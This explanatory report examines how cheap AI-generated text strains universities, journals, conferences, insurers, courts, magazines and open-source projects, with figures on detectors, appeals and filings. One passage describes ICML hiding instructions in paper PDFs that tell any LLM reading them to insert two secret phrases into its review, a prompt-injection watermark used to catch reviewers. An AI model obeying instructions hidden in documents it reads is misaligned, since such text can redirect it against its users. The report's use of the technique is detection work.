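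The results for humanizers conflict. In Jabarian and Imas's test, Pangram caught at least 95% of the passages rewritten by StealthGPT, but in Karr and colleagues' test it missed more than 96% of those rewritten by Undetectable AI. The tests also used different LLMs, kinds of writing and versions of Pangram, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the humanizer. But a student only needs one tool that works, so the Undetectable AI result is probably the better guide to what a determined cheat can do.

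None of these tests used ordinary coursework, and none settles whether the bias Liang and colleagues found persists. The closest is *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), which ran Pangram and GPTZero on real application essays from before ChatGPT. Both wrongly flagged very few essays when the researchers counted only the label "AI". When they also counted "mixed" labels and accepted lower confidence, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold, so a university's error rate with the same software could depend on its settings.

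### What a small error rate means for a university

Suppose 100,000 students each hand in one honest essay a year, and the university's detector has a false positive rate of 0.5%. The detector will flag 500 essays a year, and if the university treats a flag as proof, it will accuse 500 innocent students.

Suppose another 10,000 students hand in AI-written essays against the rules. If the detector catches 90% of these, 9,000 of the 9,500 flags are correct, or about 95%. If most of the cheats start using a good humanizer and the catch rate drops to 5%, only 500 of 1,000 flags are correct. The number of honest students flagged is still 500, but a flagged student is now as likely to be honest as to have cheated. The university wouldn't know which situation it was in. Mount Royal University's *Advisory* makes a similar point about the unknown share of students who use AI.

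At the prices Jabarian and Imas report for long passages, checking all 110,000 essays with Pangram would cost only about $5,000. But if staff spent an hour investigating each of the 9,500 flags, the work would take one person about five years.

Washington State University had a rule against relying on an AI detector alone, but instructors still brought such cases. From 2023 to 2025, 33% of its hearings about AI ended in "not responsible" findings because the detector's report was the only evidence (Davis, 2026, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*). The rule protected those students from a penalty, but they still faced an accusation and a hearing. The university canceled its contract for Turnitin's detector in February 2026.

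Some WSU teachers objected to canceling Turnitin's AI detector. They had used it to decide when to compare an essay with a student's earlier work, according to the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026), and they pointed out that much of the case for canceling it rested on uses the university already prohibited. Using a detector to decide when to compare essays seems reasonable, as long as the teacher says nothing to the student until finding further evidence.

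Australian Catholic University had more flags than its staff could handle. Bergin (2025) reports in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* that internal documents recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct referrals in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called these figures "substantially overstated" but said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals. One nursing student waited six months for the university to clear her. Her transcript said "results withheld" while she was applying for jobs, and she thinks this was part of why she didn't get a graduate position. The university dropped Turnitin's detector in March 2025.

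Appeals and lawsuits help some students, though few can afford to sue. Aformeziem reports that in July 2025 the ombudsman for universities in England and Wales published four cases about AI accusations and sided at least partly with the student in three. In one case, a student mentioned using Google to find synonyms, and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. In January 2026 a New York judge ordered Adelphi University to clear a student's record, calling the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason", according to the Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026). The law firm LCW notes that the administrator who made the original decision also handled the appeal.

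### Watching the work instead of the text

A teacher can also ask for evidence of how a student wrote an essay, such as drafts or a version history. Pangram sells a tool that replays the writing of a Google document and shows whether the student pasted in large blocks of text. This can clear an honest student who wrote in Google Docs. It is less useful for catching cheats, who can retype a chatbot's essay by hand, and an honest student who drafts on paper may have little to show. Requests for records can also be intrusive. Australian Catholic University asked some students for their internet search histories, though it says it no longer does.

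Supervised exams avoid most of these problems because a student without a phone or laptop can't consult an LLM, and the invented students in Reading couldn't have attended in person. But a two-hour exam can't test whether someone can research and revise a long argument. The University of Sydney therefore uses both secure assessments and assessments in which students may use AI.

Oral exams can test whether students understand the longer work they submit, but staff time has been the main obstacle. At $25 an hour, a 20-minute exam costs about $8 per student, but a class of 247 would take one examiner 82 hours. Several universities have tried having AI ask the questions.

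| Trial | Format | Scale | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026), in *Explain Your Code* | Questions about the student's own program | 247 students, 546 exams | At most $1.37 per exam on average |
| Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* | Spoken exam, graded by three LLMs | 73 students | Under $1 per exam for grading |
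| *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) | Typed conversation of 20 minutes | One classroom deployment | About $0.25 per exam |

The best evidence that such exams measure something real comes from Sarne and colleagues. Students' oral scores correlated at 0.47 with their grade averages, about as strongly as grades in comparable programming courses do, whereas their code quality scores showed no such relationship. That fits the idea that working code is no longer good evidence of the ability of the person who submitted it. But a correlation with grades doesn't show how often a student who had an LLM write the program would still pass.

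Where students take the exam matters too. In Ipeirotis and Rizakos's trial at New York University, students logged in from home, according to Fortune (2026). An unsupervised student can feed the questions to another AI and read out the answers, and a typed exam makes this even easier. An AI examiner saves the cost of asking questions, but the university may still have to pay for a room and a supervisor.

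In a student survey on the New York oral exam, reported by Washington Square News (2026), 70% said it tested their understanding better, but 83% found it more stressful and only 13% preferred it to a written exam. An oral exam could create a new risk that honest students get bad marks because they are anxious or struggle to speak English under pressure.

### AI-written papers and peer reviews

Journals and conferences have to judge both the papers that authors submit and the reviews that other researchers write of them. The NeurIPS track required authors to write their own papers and use AI only for copyediting or similar small changes. On its default setting, the AI detector Pangram labeled 28% of the submissions as AI-written throughout, up from 8% in 2025. It gave that label to none of 159 papers from a similar conference in 2022.

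The detector's scores depended heavily on how it divided the text. When the organizers had it judge passages of about 100 words instead of about 300, the share of papers scoring at least 90% fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. They chose the shorter passages, with which the detector misses more AI text but is less likely to flag a whole page because of a few sentences. They rejected 178 papers (18.4%) and requested version histories for another 123 showing that the ideas came before the AI's edits. Of the rejected papers, 22 had lower scores, but their authors had denied using AI or failed to declare it.

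ICLR, another AI conference, took a milder approach to the 76,139 reviews it received for 2026. It allowed people to use LLMs if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. The organizers ran two detectors on every review. When both classified a review as entirely AI-written, the organizers told the researchers overseeing that paper, who then judged the review's quality. The organizers didn't publish a count, but Pangram estimated that 21% of the reviews were fully AI-written. Pangram sells detection software, though its low false positive rate in independent tests makes a large overcount seem unlikely.

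The organizers also looked for references to papers that don't exist, which LLMs sometimes invent. Software searched for each reference in databases and on the web. It made many mistakes, such as flagging real papers whose titles the authors had translated, so the conference rejected a submission only after at least three people had checked it. An invented reference is much better evidence of carelessness than a detector score, because anyone can check it. But authors can run the same check before they submit.

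ICML, a third AI conference, found a way to show both that reviewers had used AI and that doing so broke a rule. As Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, some reviewers had agreed not to use LLMs at all. The organizers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF for any LLM reading it to include two phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so a person had less than a one-in-ten-billion chance of using the right pair by accident.

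This caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people, and the conference rejected 497 papers as a result. The organizers put the chance of even one false accusation at 0.0001. The trick works like a watermark that the checker can add without help from the LLM's developer. A reviewer who knows about it can remove the instruction or rewrite the review, so it catches only careless people, and the 1% is best read as a minimum.

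### Paper mills and invented data

A paper mill sells authorship of mass-produced research papers, many of them fabricated. *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, *PNAS*, 2025) collected 32,786 suspected paper-mill papers. The number appearing each year was doubling every 1.5 years, compared with every 15 years for all scientific papers. At those rates, the yearly number of suspected paper-mill papers grows sixteenfold in six years, while the total for all papers grows by about a third.

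The researchers acknowledge that some of the growth could come from people looking harder for fakes. They also think most fakes remain undiscovered, and estimate that the true number may be 100 times what they found (Zimmer, 2025). Much of the problem predates ChatGPT. Of 2,213 papers that the researchers linked through duplicated images, most appeared between 2016 and 2020, and journals had retracted only 34%.

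Paper mills also depend on cooperative or inattentive journals. The researchers flagged 45 *PLOS ONE* editors for unusual patterns in the papers they handled. These editors handled 1.3% of the journal's articles but 30% of those it later retracted. One company that guaranteed publication stopped offering several journals after a major index removed them, then offered new ones. Better text detectors would do little to stop an editor who is willing to accept a fake paper.

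AI threatens the methods that found these papers. Investigators look for images that appear in several papers and for "tortured phrases", the strange wording produced when software replaces standard terms with synonyms to hide plagiarism. An image generator can make a new picture for every paper, and an LLM can paraphrase without the strange wording. Counts based on these clues could fall while fraud keeps growing.

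Invented data are harder to catch than machine prose, partly because there is less to examine. A paper contains thousands of words but may summarize an experiment in a few dozen numbers. LLM prose also has stylistic patterns that a classifier can learn, whereas a forger can draw fake measurements from the same bell-shaped distribution that real ones would follow.

Simple checks catch careless forgers. If 28 people each give a whole-number rating, the average can be 3.46 or 3.50 but never 3.47, because no whole number divided by 28 rounds to that. This check can expose a forger who makes up only the average, but not one who has an AI tool generate all 28 ratings and calculate their average.

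A text detector can't show whether an experiment happened, because a dishonest researcher can describe invented results in their own words and an honest one can have an LLM polish a description of real results. To check, a journal may need the raw data, records from the laboratory's instruments or a repeat of the experiment. Repeating it can cost as much as the original, and an honest result can also fail to repeat. ICLR could catch invented references because databases list the papers that exist, but for most experiments, only the researchers who report them have any records.

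## What happens when AI makes it cheap to file, deny and appeal?

A doctor asks an insurer to pay for a patient's scan, software helps the insurer refuse, and the patient has a chatbot write an appeal. If the policy covers the scan, the patient has told the truth and the insurer is keeping money it owes, so the insurer looks more like the attacker. If the scan is unnecessary, the persuasive appeal is the problem. "Medical necessity" is partly a matter of judgment, so both sides often believe what they write. AI makes it easier for both sides to argue, but someone still has to decide who is right.

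### Why most denials go unchallenged

American health insurers can deny a doctor's request for approval before some treatments (prior authorization), or refuse to pay the bill afterward. *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, covers bills sent to insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for individual insurance. The insurers denied about 85 million claims from doctors and hospitals in their networks, or 19%, about the same share as in 2023. Patients appealed at least 263,000 of these denials, or about 0.3%, and the insurers upheld about two-thirds of the denials that were appealed.

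Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that cover more than half of Americans on Medicare. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of prior authorization denials in 2024, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. The rate was 7.5% in 2019 and 11.7% in 2023, so AI had produced no visible jump in appeals by 2024.

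Every 1,000 such denials would lead to 115 appeals and 93 reversals. At least 9% of the denials were therefore reversible, but we don't know how many of the 885 that nobody appealed were too. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 81% reversal rate among appeals would be too high an estimate for all denials. A reversal also doesn't always mean the insurer was careless, because the doctor may have left a document out of the first request.

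An appeal checks the insurer's decision, but the patient has to do the work. If appealing takes $100 worth of the patient's time and succeeds a third of the time, it is worthwhile only for bills above $300. If a chatbot reduces the time to $10 worth, appealing is worthwhile for bills above $30. Free tools such as Fight Health Insurance and Counterforce Health already turn denial letters into appeals, according to *AI Arms Race Emerging Between Patients and Health Insurers*, Slashdot's summary of a PBS NewsHour segment. Measuring how much these tools help would require comparing their users with similar patients who appealed without them.

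More appeals may not stop wrongful denials, because an insurer that loses an appeal pays little more than it already owed. Suppose an insurer refuses valid $1,000 claims, every patient appeals, half of them win, and each appeal costs the insurer $50 to handle. The insurer still keeps an average of $450 per claim. It is in a similar position to the anonymous forger in the inspection game, who loses only the cost of a failed attempt. An appeal by itself adds very little penalty, though regulators, lawsuits and departing customers can add more.

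The outcome of an appeal may also depend on who hears it. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of the appealed denials in Medicare Advantage but only 43% on the federal marketplace, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). These figures cover only standard, non-urgent requests, so the 67% doesn't show a fall from 80.7%. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. A federal watchdog has suggested that this leads insurers to look more carefully at the first appeal.

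### Lawsuits over automated denials

State regulators surveyed 93 insurers, and 84% said they used AI or machine learning for tasks that include prior authorization, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review*. Stanford HAI's *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision Making* warns that many insurers don't document how accurate their models are. The insurers in KFF's 2025 data typically answered requests within about a day. KFF partly credits AI and electronic systems for this speed, but the response times don't show whether the decisions were correct.

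The best-known lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a program from a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the parent of the largest US health insurer. The families of two deceased patients sued in November 2023, alleging that the program overrode doctors' decisions and led UnitedHealth to end coverage of nursing care too early, according to *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case* in Becker's Payer Issues. UnitedHealth says the tool doesn't make coverage decisions.

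In February 2025 the judge dismissed several of the families' claims but let them argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts with patients (Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). In March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a wide range of documents. In August the two sides were still arguing over which defenses UnitedHealth could raise (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026), and the court had not decided whether the program caused wrongful denials. Patients have also sued Cigna and Humana, according to DistilINFO. The Cigna suit alleges that an algorithm let doctors reject claims in batches without reading them.

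The denial rate on HealthCare.gov had not risen by 2024, which suggests that AI hasn't made insurers much more willing to deny claims. But insurers could be denying different claims at the same rate, and nobody has published a comparison of how often denials were correct before and after insurers adopted AI.

### Hospitals' AI against insurers' AI

Doctors and hospitals use AI to write requests and appeals, and insurers use it to sort and evaluate them. *Administrative AI* (Peterson Health Technology Institute, 2026) estimates that each round of a prior authorization request costs the insurer $40–50 and the provider $20–30. If AI halved the cost of each round but tripled the number of rounds, the total cost would rise by half.

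Several participants at a Peterson workshop in January 2026 had already seen "bot wars", in which automated messages multiply the exchanges over a single request. Peterson concluded that AI may have cut costs for individual organizations but had not cut them for the system as a whole. That conclusion is based on the impressions of executives and officials, not on a measurement of total costs. AI could also prevent disputes. The company running one pilot, which checked requests against an insurer's rules in real time, reported 88% fewer appeals.

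The evidence that AI raises payments is stronger, and it comes mostly from billing. Insurers usually pay for a hospital stay according to its category, and recording a complication can move the stay into a higher-paying one. AI "scribes" listen to appointments and write the notes, and other tools search the notes for more diagnoses to bill. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) examined claims to Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers for anemia after childbirth, which doctors often treat with a blood transfusion.

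| Hospitals | Maternity stays coded with anemia, 2022 | 2025 | Stays with a transfusion, 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia coding grew over 30% | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The first group may have been underreporting anemia in 2022, when its rate was half that of the other hospitals. But its rate ended up well above theirs. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with some of the fastest growth in complex coding and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria for anemia.

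Wennberg and colleagues estimate that heavier coding caused nearly two percentage points of a 9% rise in inpatient costs per member from 2023 to 2024. They infer AI's role from the timing and don't know how much of the change it caused. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association estimates that $2.3 billion in spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding (*New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Costs*). The association represents insurers, which have an interest in a high estimate. A provider-side expert quoted by HFMA (2026), an association of healthcare finance managers, says that hospitals are simply documenting illness more accurately. Both sides could be partly right, since an accurate diagnosis can still raise the bill for the same care.

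Peterson cites an estimate that AI scribes save each physician only about two hours a year, but also describes a hospital group whose revenue rose by $1,004 per provider per month after it adopted one. Some insurers have responded by using algorithms to pay less for certain complex visits. Because these cuts are broad, they also lower payments to hospitals that never bought AI scribes, which tend to be smaller, rural or independent.

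### More lawsuits without lawyers

Courts offer better data, because the US federal courts record whether each side has a lawyer. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) covers about 4.5 million civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions and mass litigation. Cases involving someone without a lawyer averaged about 23,000 a year from 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 by May 2026.

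| | Before LLMs | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases with a self-represented party | 11% | 16.8% |
| Court record entries per self-represented case | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Court record entries per case with lawyers | 18.2 | 22.5 |
| Self-represented cases that judges dismissed | 60% | 63% |
| Self-represented cases that settled | 20% | 23% |

The entries are motions, responses, orders and similar documents from a case's first 180 days, and the last two rows cover cases that ended within that time. Cases took about as long as before. But total entries per court from self-represented cases were up 158% by spring 2025, because there were more cases and each had more entries.

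Something other than AI could have caused the rise in filings. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) therefore compares ordinary cases with prisoners' petitions in the same 89 court districts, since a local change such as a new filing fee should affect both. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more in ordinary cases than in prisoners' petitions, or 5.7 after adjusting for earlier trends. Prisoners are an imperfect comparison because about 90% of them already had no lawyer, so their rate had little room to rise.

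Differences between types of case also suggest that AI contributed to the rise in self-represented litigation. The self-represented share of civil rights plaintiffs, who have to write a complaint setting out what happened, rose from 26% to 38%. Zhang and colleagues found no rise in California's small claims courts, where the form is one page long and lawyers can't appear. Shah and Levy ran the AI detector Pangram on 1,600 federal complaints, including many by lawyers. It flagged AI text in one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022 and in 18% of those from early 2026.

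AI doesn't seem to have made these plaintiffs more likely to win. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) flagged complaints whose style resembled AI writing, using a threshold set on complaints from before ChatGPT. The flagged complaints cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4 in the others. Among cases that had ended, judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged ones and 53.6% of the others. This doesn't show that AI lowers anyone's chances, because people with weaker cases may rely more on AI, and the comparison group surely includes AI users whose complaints weren't flagged.

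### Invented citations and judges' use of AI

Some of those citations are to cases that don't exist. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that contained cases ChatGPT had invented. By May 2026 sanctions were common enough for Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, to publish an "employer playbook" for attacking plaintiffs' use of AI (cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, 2026). *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026) reports that the firm counted 49% more employment lawsuits by people without lawyers in 2025.

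Inventing a case is a poor way to cheat because the other side can look it up in seconds, and most people who file one have probably been fooled themselves. A real case that doesn't support the argument takes longer to deal with because somebody has to read it. At the citation rates above, a 5,000-word complaint written with a chatbot contains about 30 citations instead of 22, and the extra eight take the filer no additional work. If each takes ten minutes to check, the other side's lawyer spends another 80 minutes on them, and perhaps the judge does too.

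Judges can't easily use AI to keep up with more filings. According to Shah and Levy, current guidance bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions, and only Congress can create more judgeships. Shah and Levy suggest relaxing the guidance, sending simple cases to magistrate judges, or creating a new lower court that would sort the simplest cases mostly with AI.

Accuracy would be a misleading measure of a program that recommends which cases to reject. Plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time from 1998 to 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. A program that recommended rejecting all of their cases would have been 96% accurate but missed everyone who deserved to win. A court would need to know how many good cases the program rejects, which means having judges fully consider a random sample of the rejected ones.

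### How both sides can pay more for the same odds

Suppose a patient and an insurer dispute a $10,000 bill. With equal tools, each has a 50% chance of winning. AI costs $500, and if only one side has it, that side wins 70% of the time. Each side files 20 pages without AI and 60 with it.

| Who buys AI | Patient's average result | Insurer's average result | Pages the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
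| Neither | $5,000 | $5,000 | 40 |
| Only the patient | $6,500 | $3,000 | 80 |
| Only the insurer | $3,000 | $6,500 | 80 |
| Both | $4,500 | $4,500 | 120 |

The patient and the insurer each gain $1,500 by buying AI, whatever the other does, so both buy it. Their odds then return to 50%, each is $500 worse off, and the judge has three times as much to read. If AI were free, neither side would lose money, but the judge would still have the extra reading. If AI replaced expensive lawyers, both sides could even end up better off while the court fell further behind.

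Shah and Levy's data look somewhat like this, since entries per case rose on both sides while outcomes hardly changed. They warn of an arms race in which filings keep growing without settling more disputes. But in the example, the merits don't matter. AI could help a judge reach the right answer by bringing out facts that one side would otherwise have missed.

### When cheaper arguments help the weaker side

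The example also starts from equal odds, unlike many real disputes. A patient who can't afford a lawyer and doesn't know how to appeal has no chance against an insurer that already has professional help. If AI gives that patient a 40% chance of recovering $10,000 that the insurer owes, the extra paperwork does some good. Nan Zhong, a father whose family is suing over college admissions, says in Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that AI is "a game changer" for people like him, who speak English as a second language and have no legal training.

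Zhang and colleagues model who would take up this opportunity. A person can hire a lawyer for a fee p, prepare the case alone at a cost m, or drop it. If the chance of winning is l with a lawyer and s without one, going alone is the best choice when the value of winning, v, lies in the range

m/s ≤ v ≤ (p − m)/(l − s)

Suppose a lawyer costs $10,000 and wins half the time, while representing yourself takes $3,000 worth of effort and works 20% of the time. People with claims worth between $15,000 and about $23,300 represent themselves. If AI halves the effort, that range widens to between $7,500 and about $28,300. People with claims between $7,500 and $15,000 now find it worthwhile to go to court. People with claims between about $23,300 and $28,300 stop hiring lawyers, and their chance of winning falls from 50% to 20%, but they save enough on legal fees to make up for it.

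So far, the rise in self-represented plaintiffs seems to come more from new people suing than from people dropping their lawyers. In the districts that Zhang and colleagues studied, cases with lawyers on both sides grew by 21% from 2022 to 2025, though they were still 3% below their 2019 level. The new plaintiffs aren't mainly the poorest. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with fee waivers, which courts grant to people who can't afford to file, fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, but the number with waivers still rose by roughly 30% because the total grew so much.

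More filings can mean more people getting something, even if the odds stay the same. In Shah and Levy's data, settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 to over 900 a quarter, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to over 2,500. That is roughly one more settlement for every two or three more dismissals. Some defendants may have paid what they owed, while others may have paid a few thousand dollars because fighting a weak case would have cost more. Data on the size of the settlements and the strength of the claims would help distinguish these cases.

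A falling success rate wouldn't settle the question either. Suppose that out of 1,000 denials, patients used to appeal 10 and win 8. With AI, they appeal 300 and win 120. The success rate has halved, but 112 more people have been paid. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the 112 were entitled to the money and on what it cost to handle the 290 additional appeals.

A good test would randomly choose half of an insurer's regions and offer AI help to all patients with denied claims there, and to none elsewhere. Independent doctors would judge each case from the medical records without seeing the letters. If AI improves access, the insurer will pay more of the claims that the doctors consider valid. If AI mainly adds to the dispute, patients and the insurer will exchange more letters but the same claims will be paid as before, or persuasive letters will win payment for invalid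 ones. The trial would have to cover whole regions because an insurer that expects everyone to appeal might automate its replies, or might deny fewer valid claims in the first place.

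## What do institutions do when they can no longer judge the submission itself?

Unlike courts, which have to rule on every case filed, employers, magazines and software projects can choose which submissions to read and on what terms. Many relied on the effort of writing to limit the number of submissions and to show who was serious. AI removes most of that effort, so they need another way to choose.

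### How a costly letter carries information

Suppose an employer wants to interview strong applicants but can't tell them from weak ones. An interview is worth 3 units of effort to either kind of applicant. Writing a good letter takes a strong applicant 1 unit, because the work is familiar, and takes a weak one 5. If the employer interviews only people who send good letters, a strong applicant gains 2 by writing one and a weak applicant would lose 2. Only strong applicants write, so the employer can identify them even if the letters contain nothing useful. The economist Michael Spence described this mechanism, now called costly signaling, in 1973.

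An employer can use a letter to screen applicants only while an interview is worth the effort of writing one to strong applicants but not to weak ones. Suppose a letter takes a strong applicant 1 unit of effort and a weak applicant 5. If an LLM cuts these to 0.1 and 0.5, everyone writes and the employer learns nothing. Asking for ten letters would bring the effort back to 1 and 5. But if the LLM lets everyone write an equally good letter with 0.1 units of effort, no number of letters will help, because any number that deters weak applicants also deters strong ones.

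### What happened to proposals on Freelancer.com

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this effect on Freelancer.com, where people apply for short online jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. They had an LLM score about 1.6 million proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well each fit the job. A proposal copied from another application got no credit for fit.

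| | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average proposal score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helped as much as a better proposal | $26 | $15 |
| Extra chance of a five-star result per point of score | 1.7 percentage points | none |

A "better proposal" here is one that scored one standard deviation higher. The "after" figures, except for the number of applications, cover jobs posted from late March 2024.

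The old signal took surprisingly little effort. Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of a minute and a half reading a job post and writing a proposal. Those who spent longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals at the click of a button. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, and the longer workers spent on them, the lower they tended to score.

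To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated it without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were hired less when employers chose mostly on price. Wages fell by 5%, which roughly offset employers' losses from hiring weaker workers.

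These figures describe a simulated market. In the real market, employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024, even though a better proposal no longer predicted better work. The simulation also deliberately leaves out any change AI may have made to what freelancers can do.

### How Clarkesworld reopened

The science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld had a similar problem with stories. It paid 12 cents a word for up to 22,000 words, so a long story could earn over $2,600. In February 2023, 38% of the month's submissions were spam that led to bans, according to Willison in *A Concerning Trend*. The magazine closed to submissions that month and reopened in March.

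Since then, software written by the editor, Neil Clarke, has sent suspicious stories to a separate queue. In *2025 Clarkesworld Submission Stats* (2026) and earlier posts, Clarke says he reads this queue himself and moves a story back if he thinks the software was wrong. The magazine has published some of these stories. He keeps the software's rules secret and changes them often, and he bans an author only when he is certain.

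This works partly because mistakes do little harm. An AI-written story that gets past the software still has to be good, and only 179 of the 14,805 submissions in 2025 reached the second round. An honest author placed in the wrong queue usually waits an extra few hours to two weeks.

Some honest authors may still lose out. When Clarke suspects AI but isn't sure, he rejects the story and flags the author for closer scrutiny in future. He says these stories would have been rejected anyway, but nobody else can check this. Suspicious stories account for roughly all of the growth in the magazine's submissions, since both rose by about 130 a month in 2025. Clarke says the queue has added substantially to his work, which he accepts to keep the magazine open to unknown writers.

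### Which of these arms races involve fraud?

Security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders start from the case of Clarkesworld in *AI-Generated Text and the Detection Arms Race* (Schneier on Security, February 2026). They argue that many institutions relied on the difficulty of writing to limit how much they received, and are now in arms races with the people who write to them. Their examples include newspapers, legislatures, courts, journals, schools, open-source projects and employers. They recommend using AI to help with the load "even though the defensive AI will never achieve supremacy". They welcome some of the extra writing, because AI gives everyone the writing help that rich people have always been able to hire.

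Their examples mix two problems, though. Some people deceive the institution, while others simply send it more than it can read.

| Institution | Fraud | Only volume |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | A lobbyist writes as hundreds of different voters | Hundreds of voters each get help from a chatbot |
| Employer | An applicant invents experience | Applicants polish their letters and apply for more jobs |
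| Magazine | An author breaks a rule against AI | Authors send more stories to a magazine that allows AI |
| Court | A litigant makes up facts | People who can't afford lawyers bring genuine disputes |
| Software project | Someone reports a flaw that doesn't exist | Many people report real flaws |

Except at the magazine, where using AI is itself the offense, the same text could be honest or fraudulent, so better detection of AI writing usually wouldn't show which it is. A legislature could catch the lobbyist by contacting a sample of the supposed voters, and a programmer can test whether a reported flaw exists. Schneier and Sanders are probably right that no detector will reliably separate human from machine writing forever, but many institutions can rely on checks like these instead.

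Using AI to sort submissions also looks more promising when the problem is the number of submissions, because honest people have less reason to disguise what they send. The institution still needs enough time to read everything worth reading.

### Why better reports made curl's problem worse

The open-source project curl, which makes software for transferring data, has had both problems. In *The pressure* and earlier posts, Daniel Stenberg describes how the invented security reports of 2025 were replaced by a larger flood of good ones. Curl began paying for reports in April 2019 and paid over $100,000 in total for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. The share of reports that were valid fell from above 15% to about 5% in 2025.

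Curl tried milder remedies before it ended the rewards on January 31, 2026. According to LWN, a news site about open-source software, Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. People he banned could open new accounts. Public shaming helped, but not enough.

Reports fell sharply at first, but curl also moved to a different reporting platform at the same time, so the money may not have caused the drop. Other open-source projects that paid for reports, such as Ruby and Node, hadn't seen the same surge, which also suggests that money wasn't the whole explanation.

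In March curl returned to its old platform, still without rewards. Reports soon arrived at twice the 2025 rate, and the share that were real vulnerabilities recovered to about 15–16%, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*. Asked what curl had done to improve quality, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". Stenberg (2026) reports in *ignore the slop* that by October invented flaws had practically disappeared, although AI had played some part in every recent report.

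Accurate reports take more work than false ones. Suppose curl used to get 100 reports, of which 5 were real, and now gets 200, of which 30 are real. If dismissing a false report takes one hour and handling a real one takes ten, the work rises from 145 hours to 470. The true figures may be higher, since *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the time for each report at hours to days.

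Curl can't ignore the minor flaws either, because someone else can have them officially listed as vulnerabilities. Since October 26, it has instead asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where outsiders can help. Such flaws make up over 90% of submissions. Stenberg (2026) acknowledges in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that this gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a flaw before users get the fix.

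The curl project also uses AI for defense. It enrolled in a standalone scanning service run by Anthropic, and on November 5 it received one email listing 45 suspected vulnerabilities, 44 of them low severity (Stenberg, 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). Finding vulnerabilities before attackers do is valuable, but people still had to check all 45 findings.

### Fees, deposits and quotas

A small fee would have put off many of the people who sent curl invented reports. Rewards averaged about $1,150 per confirmed flaw, so someone with a 1% chance of being right could expect about $11.50 per report and would lose money on average if each report cost $20 to submit. A researcher who was right half the time could expect $575 and would hardly notice the fee.

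Stenberg rejected charging a fee to report flaws because international payments and refunds are a nuisance to manage and a fee would keep out some people who had found real flaws. Now that curl pays nothing for reports, a fee would also mean charging volunteers for helping the project.

A refundable deposit is easier on honest people, provided they get it back. Candidates for the British Parliament put down £500 and lose it unless they win more than 5% of the vote. The rule is meant to discourage frivolous candidates, but sincere candidates from small parties lose their deposits too. A software project that took deposits would likewise risk penalizing a researcher who made an honest mistake.

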